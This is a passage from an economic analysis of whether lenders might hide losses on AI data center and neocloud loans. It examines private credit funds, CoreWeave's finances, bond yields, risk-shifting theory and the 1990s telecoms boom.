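A life insurer's accounts depend more on a loan's rating than on its reported value, and many private loans have ratings that the public cannot see. Fund managers obtain these ratings partly to attract insurers. The Financial Stability Board notes that smaller agencies provide a growing number of them and that some are reportedly inflated, although some people it consulted said that the agencies analyze private loans much as they do public ones. If an agency is slow to downgrade a data center loan, the insurer can keep reporting the loan at its original value and holding too little capital against it.

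Private credit may make up around 10 percent of North American life insurers' portfolios, though this estimate relies on rough proxies. The conflict of interest is greatest when a private equity firm owns the insurer, because the firm in some cases earns fees for managing the insurer's assets and may choose loans that its own funds have made. US insurers owned by private equity firms now owe policyholders nearly $900 billion, up from $67 billion in 2012.

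European insurers are less exposed. Cera and colleagues estimate that euro area insurers hold about €211 billion of private credit, or 2.3 percent of their assets. They simulated a severe wave of defaults, with average losses of 5 percent on ordinary private loans and 24 percent on software loans. The direct losses looked manageable, and most of the damage came from the fall in share and bond prices that they assumed would follow. They warn that the exposure could grow quickly if private credit finances more of the AI buildout.

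### Do closed-end funds have less reason to hide losses?

A closed-end fund keeps its investors' money until the fund winds up, so they cannot rush to withdraw it. Most private credit funds are closed-end, and Cera and colleagues find that they have little debt on average. Defenders of private credit can argue that such a fund has much less reason than a bank to conceal a bad loan. They are right that it has much less reason to take the gamble that tempts thinly capitalized banks. Delay in recording a loss also does less harm in a closed-end fund, because the same investors bear the loss whenever the manager records it.

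However, the manager's interests differ from the fund's. Suppose a manager charges 1.25 percent a year on the reported value of a $2 billion fund. Overstating the loans by 5 percent would bring in an extra $1.25 million a year, which seems a small reward for risking a lawsuit. But if a clean record helps the manager raise another $3 billion, the new fund would bring in $37.5 million a year, or 30 times as much. (Some funds charge fees on the amount invested instead, so that a lower valuation changes nothing but writing off a loan does.)

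The need to raise new money therefore looks like a stronger motive than fees on existing loans. So far, though, bad news hasn't stopped managers from raising money. Randall (2026), in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*, reported that defaults at Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were the worst since 2021, while the industry was on course for a record year of fundraising. Managers may have less to fear from admitting a few bad loans than the example implies, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

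Bank debt gives the fund itself a reason to delay recording a loss, because the banks' borrowing limits can take effect well before a BDC's regulatory limit. If the banks will lend at most 55 percent of the loans' value, a fund with $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt must repay some debt or add collateral once it marks its loans below $91 million.

The banks can also check the fund's figures. Five banks provide 63 percent of the credit committed to BDCs, so they can see when two funds report different values for the same loan. Dubitsky cites a report that JPMorgan was increasing its scrutiny of private loans, and points out that a bank might discount a loan that the fund still values at 100. But the banks have limited incentive to challenge the fund's values, because they are repaid first and would lose nothing until the fund's loans had lost about half their value.

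### When investors can leave

The argument about locked-up money does not hold for a growing group of funds that let investors withdraw money, typically each quarter and often up to 5 percent of the fund. These "semi-liquid" funds sell largely to individuals. Individual investors' share of private credit rose from almost nothing to about 13 percent in a decade, according to Wealth Professional.

When a fund overstates its value, investors who leave gain at the expense of those who stay. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and values them at $1 each, but its loans are worth only 90 cents a share. If investors withdraw 5 percent each quarter for a year at the reported price, the remaining shares are worth 87.7 cents each. The more investors suspect an overstatement, the more reason they have to leave before others do. The cap on withdrawals slows this transfer, but it also delays investors who want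 to leave.

In early 2026 wealthy investors tried to withdraw about $20 billion. The Financial Stability Board cites a report that withdrawal requests at a $33 billion fund run by Cliffwater reached 14 percent. Some funds paid in full, while others enforced their withdrawal limits. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) says requests often tested those limits. Enforcing a limit that investors agreed to in advance is different from hiding a loss, and it can spare the fund from selling sound loans cheaply.

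But withdrawals give the manager of a semi-liquid fund a short-term reason to delay recording losses, similar to a bank's. A large write-down could set off more withdrawal requests, although a modest one might calm investors who already doubt the fund's figures. A closed-end fund lacks this reason to delay. It would also be a better fit for an AI data center loan, since nobody could sell the loan quickly to pay departing investors.

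### Mortgages made in order to be sold

A lender that sells a loan soon after making it never has to record any later loss. It may also check the borrower less carefully, a problem economists found in US home lending before the 2008 crisis.

In a preliminary paper, *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, Gete and Mercader (2026) looked for the same problem in 550 mortgaged US data centers with $113 billion of debt. They could not observe which loans the banks had sold, so they classified a bank as likely to sell if its balance sheet showed few loans and large trading operations. Data centers financed by these banks had about 3.5 times as much debt relative to their floor area, rent and estimated value as other mortgaged data centers. Compared only with similar properties financed by banks likely to keep their loans, they had about twice as much debt relative to floor area and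 2.1 to 2.5 times as much relative to value.

Careless lending is one explanation. Another is that the two groups of banks finance different kinds of buildings. The median debt per property was $149 million at banks likely to sell their loans and $10 million at banks likely to keep them. The comparisons adjust for floor area and location, but not for electrical capacity. A building with a lot of power and cooling equipment costs far more per square foot than an ordinary one, and would support a larger loan.

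The paper also finds that 39 percent of the properties had debts greater than their estimated value. That estimate is the highest of a tax assessment, a figure based on basic rent, and the land's value. These measures leave out much of what makes a data center valuable to a tenant. The average debt is 6.3 times the estimated value, which is hard to believe of real mortgages, though the median is a more ordinary 0.6. Gete and Mercader also have no data on whether the loans were repaid, so their results are a reason to check lending standards but not yet evidence of bad loans.

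Resale is already a large business. CREFC, a trade body for commercial property lenders, counts about $57 billion of US securities backed by data centers issued since 2021, including about $26 billion in 2025. Few of the underlying mortgages have fallen due, and the servicers that would handle any defaults are unsure how to value the buildings, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Transparency, Operating Concerns Raise Alarms In Ballooning CMBS Market*. One analyst told Bisnow that an investor in some of the deals would be "woefully underinformed".

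## Are failing AI borrowers being kept alive today?

The accounting rules give owners and lenders room to hide a bad AI loan, but zombie lending also requires failing borrowers. This section therefore starts with what AI companies earn.

### Is the money coming in?

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent from a year earlier, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay in future, rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September. That is about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and 2.8 times the company's $46.9 billion of debt.

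CoreWeave and its rival Nebius both say customers want more computing power than they can deliver (Sirois 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, has also said that the worry in AI is keeping up with demand. All three companies profit when investors believe this, but the recovery in chip rents since late 2025 supports their claims.

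CoreWeave has to build most of the capacity for its backlog before it can collect the revenue, and its customers have to be able to pay. Microsoft, which provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, can. OpenAI depends partly on investors, and it has reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending boom* (Estrada, 2026). The ECB warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge", because some of the buyers are spending their suppliers' money.

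The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position. S&P expects Meta's free cash flow to be minus $22 billion in 2026, minus $71 billion in 2027 and minus $39 billion in 2028, with capital spending of $140 billion, more than $225 billion and $252 billion in those years. These forecasts imply that Meta's operations will bring in about $118 billion in cash in 2026 and $213 billion in 2028. Meta would be short of cash only because it was building so much, and it could pay its interest many times over.

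S&P says it is "unclear" when Meta's new AI products will earn more than they cost, while Meta says AI is already improving its advertising business. If S&P's doubts are right, Meta's shareholders will have made a poor investment, but its lenders should still be repaid.

### Why a growing company can look like a zombie

CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter was $207 million, about a quarter of its $846 million interest bill. Many studies would call a company a zombie after three years of such a shortfall. They usually exempt companies less than ten years old, but CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and will soon pass that age.

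The test is flawed because a company pays interest on a new site before the site earns anything. Suppose two companies each owe 400 at 8 percent interest, or 32 a year, and each site costs 100. The first company has one open site, which earns 12 a year, and three under construction. The second has four open sites that earn only 3 a year each. Neither starts another site, and each borrows 20 to cover this year's shortfall.

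| | Growing company | Failing company |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year | 12 | 12 |
| Interest this year | 32 | 32 |
| Share of interest covered | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Earnings next year | 48 | 12 |
| Interest next year | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Share of interest covered | 143 percent | 36 percent |

Both companies borrow to pay interest this year, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether each open site earns enough to cover the interest on its own debt. The growing company's open site earns 12 against interest of 8, while each of the failing company's sites earns 3 against the same 8.

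Outsiders can't run this comparison on CoreWeave, because it doesn't publish profits for each site. The available figures mostly suggest a growing company. In the third quarter, its operating income fell $639 million short of its interest, while it spent $14.5 billion on new equipment and buildings. Expansion therefore made up about 96 percent of the two amounts combined. For 2027, analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion and run short of cash by more than $27 billion. Operations and customers' prepayments would have to cover the rest of the spending, up to $19 billion.

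Growth alone may not be enough, though. CoreWeave aims to finish 2026 with revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Its current interest bill comes to $3.4 billion a year. To cover that, it would need to keep about 16 or 17 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income, and it kept less than 6 cents in the third quarter. The margin should improve as half-finished sites open, but the interest bill will grow too. (Leaving depreciation out of the calculation would make CoreWeave look much healthier. That would be misleading, because it has to repay its chip loans while the chips are losing value.)

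So CoreWeave might turn out like either company in the table. Its low interest cover is consistent with both, and we can only learn which one it resembles from its profits over the next year or two.

### What did the credit markets do in autumn 2026?

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. By mid-October they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The higher yield showed what investors would charge for new bonds, though the interest on the existing ones didn't change. At 15 percent, borrowing another $1 billion would cost CoreWeave about $53 million a year more than in June.

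Prices then got worse, and a different CoreWeave bond, due in 2031, yielded 18 percent in late November, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). A spread of 13.14 percentage points, one measure of the market price of default risk, implied a 68 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years.

That probability is likely too high as a forecast. The usual calculation assumes that investors would recover about 40 percent after a default and that the whole spread covers expected losses, but investors also want a reward for bearing risk. If that reward made up half of the spread, the same calculation would give about 42 percent, which is still alarming for a company whose revenue has more than doubled in a year.

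Yields like these are the opposite of subsidized credit, since CoreWeave's bondholders were demanding far more than they had in June.

CoreWeave responded by planning to slow borrowing at its parent company. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that it did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent through 2027 "at current yields". He still projected up to $5 billion of new debt there over that period. A company that needed new loans to meet old payments could not easily refuse them. CoreWeave had alternatives, including about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits that it expected within three months, and a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. It had also raised about $4.2 billion from convertible bonds during the third quarter.

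CoreWeave's main alternative was another loan secured on chips and a Meta contract. Banks first discussed a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent and then marketed the loan at 7.6 percent or more, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Investors offered more than $10 billion, which was enough to lower the yield again, and CoreWeave completed the six-year loan in early December, raising $4.35 billion at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate (金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026)). The floating-rate part of a similar Meta-backed loan in March cost 2.25 points above the benchmark. Investors had therefore become more cautious even about Meta's contracts, though they were still eager to lend against them.

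CoreWeave's unsecured bonds also rose that week. One due in 2032 traded at 79.25 cents on the dollar on December 3, up from a low of 71.75 the week before.

Bloomberg reported in November that QTS, a data center operator owned by Blackstone, had cut a planned private debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million. Some investors thought the yield was too low, and others already held as much QTS debt as they wanted. Blackstone could have offered a higher yield, but that would have given investors a reason to demand more from its other companies (金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026)).

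QTS was not in distress. The vehicle behind the sale owns 12 data centers, all fully leased to investment-grade hyperscalers for initial terms of 15 to 20 years. KBRA (2026) had rated its loans A+ in July. The cut shows that lenders would reject a price they disliked even from a sound borrower.

QTS's borrowing costs had been rising all year. In April, one of its vehicles sold bonds at 1.375 percentage points above US government debt, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). In August, QTS paid a yield of 7.228 percent on $3.9 billion of bonds for a Microsoft data center, although investors had offered to buy about six times that amount (鲍, in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*). The November notes paid 2.45 points above their benchmark. The deals differ in length, rating and type of buyer, so the comparison is rough, but every change was upward.

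Pimco, which had bought most of the Hyperion bonds, sold about half of that holding and about half of its $10 billion holding of bonds for an Oracle data center in Michigan. It profited because it had bought both at a discount and sold while prices were high. 杨 reports in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌* that the Michigan bonds later fell from an issue price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88.

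Pimco may have expected trouble, or it may just have wanted to reduce two very large positions. It remained one of the largest holders of both issues, and it bought $4 billion of SpaceX debt. Pimco's ability to sell matters more for zombie lending than its motive, because an investor who can sell has little reason to help a weak borrower hide its problems. However, whoever bought Pimco's bonds now bears the losses.

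S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative on October 30. A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years, and a one-notch cut would still leave Meta well inside investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P was concerned that Meta's debts, including leases, could exceed one year's earnings by 2027, up from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025. Few companies with debts that small relative to earnings are close to failing.

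S&P also lowered its outlook on Meta's two project vehicles, so the warning matters most to an investor who owns all three sets of bonds and treats them as separate risks. The warning came years before Meta could leave either campus, which is earlier than one would expect if someone were hiding a loss.

Weaker companies had to offer investors more. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, made large concessions to get its financing in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Reuters found that investors were distinguishing companies with established earnings from those relying on future revenue, and that data center debt had fallen the most, as reported in The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). This suggests that lenders were not propping up AI borrowers indiscriminately.

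### A safe loan can still support a weak company

CoreWeave's secured lenders accept interest of about 7.5 percent, while buyers of its unsecured bonds want 15 percent or more. Both rates can be reasonable because the secured lenders have first claim on the chips and on Meta's payments.

But the safe loan can reduce what unsecured bondholders recover. Suppose a company has assets of 100, secured debts of 40 and unsecured debts of 60. If it fails and its assets sell for 70 percent of their stated value, the secured lenders take 40 and the bondholders share the remaining 30, which is half of what they are owed. Now suppose that before failing, the company bought chips for 20 with 18 of new secured debt and 2 of its own cash. Its assets of 118 would sell for 82.6. If secured lenders are repaid in full first, they take 58 and leave 24.6 for the bondholders, or 41 percent of what they are owed.

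CoreWeave said its new Meta loan would finance more than 90 percent of the related spending, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the proportions in the example are close to the real ones. Each such loan lets the parent expand with very little of its own money, and the subsidiary's spare cash can help pay the interest on the parent's bonds.

This arrangement can keep a weak parent company going for a long time, but it differs from evergreening because no lender has to be lenient. Those who lent against the Meta contract did so because they expected it to repay them, and they would presumably have made the same loan if CoreWeave had owed them nothing before. The new loans could still delay a failure, because they let CoreWeave keep adding sites before anyone knows whether the existing ones earn enough.

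This support can stop suddenly, which puts bondholders at risk. If Meta and Microsoft signed no new contracts, CoreWeave would have little to offer secured lenders, and the parent company would have to pay its own debts from what its existing sites earned.

### Do AI borrowers meet the conditions for zombie lending?

The table applies the main conditions for zombie lending to the evidence up to early December 2026.

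| Condition | Hyperscalers | Project vehicles | Neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower cannot pay from operations | No | Not while a strong tenant pays rent; unknown for unfinished sites | CoreWeave cannot yet, mostly because it is expanding |
| Its credit is subsidized | No sign of it | No; investors have demanded more | No for bonds; unclear for supplier credit |
| The lender is weak | Mostly no | Mostly no, apart from some thin first-loss slices | Mostly no, but suppliers have reasons to be generous |
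| The lender can hide a loss | Hardly, since the bonds trade | Yes for private loans, hardly for traded bonds | Yes for private and supplier loans, hardly for bonds |

Hyperscalers are clearly not zombie borrowers. Oracle is the weakest of them, with a rating one step above junk, but its borrowing costs have risen as its finances have weakened, which is how lending normally works.

Project vehicles are harder to judge because many have no operations yet. Hyperion earns no rent until 2029, so it could not pay interest from its own income today even if the project were going well, and its lenders agreed to this from the start. A vehicle whose building opens late, or whose tenant is a start-up, could meet the first condition within a year or two. If private funds hold the loan, outsiders might not find out for some time.

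Neoclouds are the AI borrowers that come closest to zombie lending, but judging by CoreWeave, they clearly meet only one of its conditions, mostly because they are expanding. Credit from chip suppliers deserves the most attention, because the supplier also profits from selling the chips. The interest rates on that credit would show whether it is subsidized, but CoreWeave has published little about them.

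Most lenders in this market also don't meet the condition of being weak. The ECB finds that euro area banks have plenty of capital and no material direct exposure to a fall in the value of AI assets, though they could suffer through their ties to other financial firms. Private credit funds also have plenty of equity. This makes zombie lending less likely but doesn't rule it out, since strong lenders sometimes evergreen loans too.

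### Has any lender given an AI borrower extra time?

Lenders have waived breaches of loan terms by at least one AI borrower. CoreWeave disclosed before its 2025 stock market listing that it had broken some terms of a chip-backed loan and received a waiver. This looks like ordinary patience, because CoreWeave was growing quickly, soon raised new money from shareholders, and has since repaid much of that older debt.

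QTS is a less obvious case. It had planned to use the $800 million to replace an existing five-year bank loan, which will now stay in place. The banks have not forgiven any debt, and the vehicle's tenants are paying. But if the old loan had been due that month, QTS would have had to offer investors a better price, find the cash elsewhere or ask its banks for an extension.

None of the autumn's other events involved a lender reducing interest, adding it to the debt or postponing a due date for an AI borrower that could not pay. In CleanSpark's case, the borrower made concessions to the investors. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is the closest to a standing rescue, but CoreWeave reports that its capacity is sold out, so it has had little need of the promise.

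This absence is only moderately reassuring, because a few private funds can agree on a rescue and tell only their own investors. Most AI loans are also young, and a lender rarely needs to rescue a borrower in the first two years, when the borrower is still receiving construction money and no principal is due.

### The loans that fall due from 2027 to 2029

Moody's expects refinancing to matter most from 2027 to 2029, because many loans across the economy fall due then. It warned in October that delays in construction or power supply can postpone a data center's income and make its loan harder to refinance, and that a finished building may still lack electricity or paying users. The warning appears in EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), along with the lenders' defense. Ares says it signs investment-grade hyperscalers to leases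 of 12 to 15 years that the tenants cannot terminate. Blackstone says most of its initial leases run 15 to 20 years and that 96 percent of its counterparties are investment-grade companies.

The defense works for those buildings, because a lender who takes over a loan in 2028 on a building with 12 years of guaranteed rent from Microsoft faces little risk. It is weaker for the industry as a whole, because leases are getting shorter in some of the largest deals. Blue Owl told Reuters that its leases generally run 15 to 20 years, but its funds own most of Hyperion, where Meta can leave after four years.

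Even a fully rented building can be hard to refinance if interest rates rise. Suppose a building earns $100 million a year after running costs, and new lenders require earnings of at least 1.25 times the interest. Annual interest can then be at most $80 million, so the higher the rate, the less the owner can borrow.

| Interest rate | Largest new loan | Result if the old loan is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
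| 7 percent | $1,143 million | The owner repays it with money to spare |
| 8 percent | $1,000 million | The owner just repays it |
| 9 percent | $889 million | The owner is $111 million short |

The tenant pays in full in every row. In the last row, the owner could put in $111 million, or the existing lender could extend the loan until rates fall. An extension would be sensible, but outsiders couldn't tell it from one made to avoid recording a loss.

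How lenders treat buildings without a tenant would be more informative. If a building still had no power or no customer in 2028, and its lenders extended the loan, added the unpaid interest to the debt and kept valuing the loan near its full amount, they would be doing what Japanese banks did in the 1990s. The first extension might be a reasonable bet that a late grid connection will arrive, but a second or third would be much harder to defend.

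Chip loans mostly avoid a single large repayment at the end. They are most likely to run into trouble when customer contracts end. For CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 loan, that will be around 2029, when many building loans also fall due.

How hard those years will be depends partly on how much the hyperscalers borrow at the same time. Pimco expected in mid-November that slower construction and fewer new bonds would ease the pressure on AI borrowers, according to 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). Pimco would benefit from this, since it still owns billions of dollars of these bonds. Its expectation is also hard to reconcile with S&P's forecast that Meta alone will raise its capital spending by 60 percent in 2027. If S&P is right, small developers looking for new lenders will be competing with Meta for the same money.

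### Could public support keep AI borrowers alive?

A government can subsidize a failing borrower even when every private lender is strict. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee that "allows the financing to happen". After critics attacked the idea, OpenAI restated it more vaguely as the private sector and government each "playing their part" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*).

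None of the AI loans and bonds described so far carries a federal guarantee. The clearest federal help has been the SEC staff's August 2026 letter, which makes data center deals easier to sell but doesn't protect their buyers.

A government guarantee would greatly reduce what a lender loses by waiting. Take the earlier example of a lender that can call in a loan of 100 and recover 60, or wait for a one-in-four chance of recovering 100 and otherwise recover 40. Without a guarantee, waiting costs the lender 5 on average. Suppose the government covers 80 percent of any loss. Calling in the loan now brings the lender 92, with 60 from the borrower and 32 from the government, while waiting brings an average of 91. Waiting therefore costs the lender only 1, but it raises the government's average cost from 32 to 36. Even a small advantage, such as better-looking accounts while the lender raises its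 next fund, would be enough to make it wait.

The guarantee would also lower the borrower's interest rate from the start. An AI company that could not pay its debts might then meet the usual test for subsidized credit even though no lender had given it favorable treatment. Supporters could argue, perhaps correctly, that a guarantee would get useful power plants and data centers built sooner. A government could limit the damage by covering only new construction and refusing to extend the guarantee when a loan falls due, but refusing would be difficult if a large developer were about to fail.

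Investors might also expect a rescue that nobody has promised. CoreWeave's bond prices suggest they don't expect one for neoclouds, since investors would not demand a yield of 15 or 18 percent on a bond they thought the government was likely to save. Prices are much weaker evidence about the hyperscalers, whose profits alone can explain their low borrowing costs.

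## Does debt make companies keep building when returns are poor?

A lenient lender can keep an old project going, but the borrower decides whether to start a new one. Heavy debt could make a borrower keep building after poor returns, because its owners have little left to lose if the next project fails too. It could also make the borrower stop building, because most of the gains from a new project would go to its lenders.

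### When owners gain from a bad bet

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a conflict between a company's owners and its creditors. The owners of a heavily indebted company, like those of a thinly capitalized lender, can gain from a bad gamble because their creditors bear much of the loss. Economists call taking such gambles risk-shifting.

Suppose a company has 60 in cash and can spend all of it on an expansion. The expansion has a 20 percent chance of bringing in 200 and otherwise brings in nothing. It brings in 40 on average, so the company loses 20 on average by building it. The table shows the average amount each group receives.

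| Company's debt | Owners, if it stops | Owners, if it expands | Lenders, if it stops | Lenders, if it expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 25 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

If the company owes 100, its owners get nothing by stopping and an average of 20 by expanding. If it owes 20, the owners have enough of their own money at stake that they prefer to stop. They prefer to expand at any debt above 25, so even a solvent company that owes 30 would take the gamble.

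Risk-shifting can explain why companies make risky bets with a large upside, but not why they would keep building for poor, predictable returns. If the expansion cost 60 and returned a certain 50, owners of the company that owes 100 would get nothing whether or not it built, and owners of the company that owes 20 would lose 10 by building. A data center leased to Microsoft for 15 years at a fixed rent gives its owner little opportunity to gamble. A neocloud that builds before it has customers, or takes out five-year loans against three-year contracts, is betting much more on future prices.

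*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) quotes a passage in which Jensen and Meckling also saw a limit to this behavior. A manager known for exploiting lenders will pay more to borrow later. If the company in the example owes 50, its owners gain 20 by gambling (30 instead of 10), so they should stop if their reputation with lenders is worth more than that. AI companies borrow often, which should restrain them as long as they expect to survive.

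### Does debt make a company a tougher rival?

*Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) adds a competitor to this story. Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a cloud company must choose between a small and a large expansion before it knows which.

| | Profit if demand is strong | Profit if demand is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small expansion | 60 | 40 | 50 |
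| Large expansion | 90 | 0 | 45 |

Without debt, the owners choose the small expansion. If the company owes 40, they average 10 from the small expansion and 25 from the large one, so they choose the large one. A rival that knows about the debt can predict this and may scale back its own plans, which leaves more customers for the indebted company. A debt-free company could also announce a large expansion, but the rival would have less reason to believe it. Borrowing can therefore raise a company's profits by making its threat to expand credible. If both companies borrow, both expand, and the extra supply pushes prices down.

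Brander and Lewis's result requires that extra output be most profitable when demand is strong, which is true of computing power. But they assume that each company's buildings and equipment are fixed, so their model is about how intensively a company uses its existing capacity. They also mention that a heavily indebted company might invest less in equipment, because its lenders would take the equipment in a bankruptcy. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether debt makes companies build more data centers.

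Renegotiation may also weaken the threat. In the example, the lender expects only 20 if the company chooses the large expansion. The lender could offer to cut the debt to 24 if the company chooses the small one instead. The lender would then get 24 for certain, and the owners would average 26 instead of 25. A rival that foresaw this deal would have no reason to retreat. Fulghieri and Nagarajan, in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, show that renegotiation can undo the commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally not when one side knows more.

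Evidence from American supermarkets suggests that debt can soften competition. In the 1990s the economist Judith Chevalier studied chains that took on heavy debt in leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money that the company must repay. When a chain announced a buyout, the share prices of its local rivals rose, and rivals were more likely to open stores in its markets. Grocery prices tended to rise after a buyout if the chain's rivals also had heavy debts, but to fall if a rival had little debt. This suggests rivals with little debt saw an indebted chain as an easy target. A neocloud that competes with Amazon or Microsoft could be in the same position.

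### Why debt can stop even a good project

In 1977, Stewart Myers described the opposite problem, debt overhang, in which a company gives up good investments because the gains would go to existing creditors. Suppose a company owes 100 and has assets of 60. A new project costs 10 and is certain to return 15, but the owners would have to provide the 10. The company would then have 75, all of which would go to its lenders, and the owners would be 10 worse off. The owners therefore refuse, although the lenders would gain even if they paid the 10 themselves.

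*Does Hedging Affect Firm Value?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2017) provides some evidence on this question from oil and gas companies whose hedges against price changes suddenly became less reliable. These companies cut investment and sold assets, and the effect came from those that already had high debts.

Debt can also restrain managers who like to expand. Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects will often spend it on bad ones, and that debt stops them by making them pay the cash out. His main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring in the early 1980s although returns were poor. The hyperscalers once fit Jensen's description well, since they had enormous profits and little debt. But his argument works best when a company borrows to pay its shareholders. A company that borrows $20 billion to build has $20 billion more to spend now, and the debt restrains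 it only when it has to repay the money or tries to borrow more.

### What do companies in trouble actually do?

Oil and gas companies also offer one of the clearest tests of risk-shifting, because they report spending on exploration for new fields separately from spending on drilling in proven ones. In Gilje's sample of 184 US companies from 1997 to 2010, 26 percent of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4 percent of other wells. On average, 32 percent of a company's investment went to exploration and unproven land. That share was about a fifth lower in years when the company's debts were in the top quarter of the sample.

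Lenders might lend more to cautious companies, so Gilje also studied the energy price falls of 1998 and 2008. He compared companies that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas, so the price falls hurt some much more than others. The estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 percent for the hard-hit companies and from 4 to 18 percent for the comparison group. The hard-hit companies reduced the risky share of their investment relative to the comparison group.

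The reduction was largest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict loan terms. None of the bank loans limited exploration directly, so the terms probably worked by giving the bank influence when a company's finances weakened. The published version (Gilje, 2016) has the same conclusions.

Assaf Eisdorfer reached the opposite conclusion in 2008. Companies usually postpone investment when the future is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. Eisdorfer found that distressed companies invested more when uncertainty rose, as they would if their owners wanted to gamble. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* found that companies' operations became riskier after they issued debt. The increase was larger at companies with low credit ratings and at those that issued no further debt, which had less need to protect their reputation. This is weaker evidence that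 debt changed companies' choices, because companies often borrow to pay for a risky expansion they would have chosen anyway.

Gilje's study measures risky investment more directly and better isolates the effect of debt, though it covers only one industry. It suggests that borrowers near default usually become cautious when their lenders watch them closely. Lenders watch CoreWeave's chip subsidiaries this way, controlling their cash and requiring them to pass regular tests or keep to a fixed schedule. CoreWeave itself, the parent company, has more freedom, so risk-shifting is more likely there.

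### How do the deals change the incentive?

Putting each site in its own special-purpose vehicle can make gambling more attractive, because the owner can abandon a failed site and keep the others. Suppose a company has two sites, each equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and has borrowed 50 against each. If a separate vehicle owns each site and the lenders have no recourse to the company, the company keeps 50 from each site that succeeds and owes nothing on one that fails, for an average total of 50. If the company itself owes the full 100, gains on one site must cover losses on the other, and its average total falls to 35.

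This advantage disappears if both sites succeed or fail together, because the owner then averages 50 whether or not they are financed separately. AI data centers depend on the same demand, so separating them is worth less than separating a hotel from a gas pipeline. A guarantee from the parent company also removes most of the advantage, and CoreWeave guarantees most of its chip loans.

Vehicles have a stronger effect on debt overhang. In the earlier example, a new lender could finance the project that costs 10 and returns 15 if it had first claim on the proceeds. It might take 11 and leave 4 for the existing lenders. A vehicle gives the new lender that first claim, which helps everyone if the project is good. But as with CoreWeave's Meta-backed loans, the new lender can be safe even if the project is bad, so its willingness to lend is weak evidence that the company should build.

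Fixed repayment schedules mostly discourage companies from building when returns are poor. They take cash out of the business before managers can spend it on another site, and they make a weak borrower ask for help sooner. But they also give borrowers a reason to hurry. A borrower whose repayments start in February needs the site to earn money by then, even if waiting for another customer would get it better terms.

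Long purchase commitments can keep construction going whether or not a company has borrowed. Suppose a company has agreed to buy chips for 100 and would have to pay 40 to cancel. It now expects the chips to bring in only 70. It would lose 30 by taking them and 40 by canceling, so it takes them, even though it would not place the same order today. Some of the building after returns fall will therefore come from old contracts.

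These contracts also make a company look more indebted just when it is doing badly. Lichtenberg reports an ECB warning that if earnings disappoint, the borrowing behind the buildout would gradually move onto companies' balance sheets and worsen their leverage and ratings. He compares this to a slower version of December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its books. The added debt would give a hyperscaler a reason to sign fewer new contracts.

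### The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2003

After a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, dozens of companies borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable. Many expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Investors funded them based on those forecasts, and suppliers and rival networks helped make the demand look real.

Equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered wireless broadband to businesses. Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. Lucent had reported sales to a customer that could pay only while Lucent kept lending. CoreWeave's vendor financing carries the same danger, although CoreWeave has far more revenue from strong customers than Winstar did.

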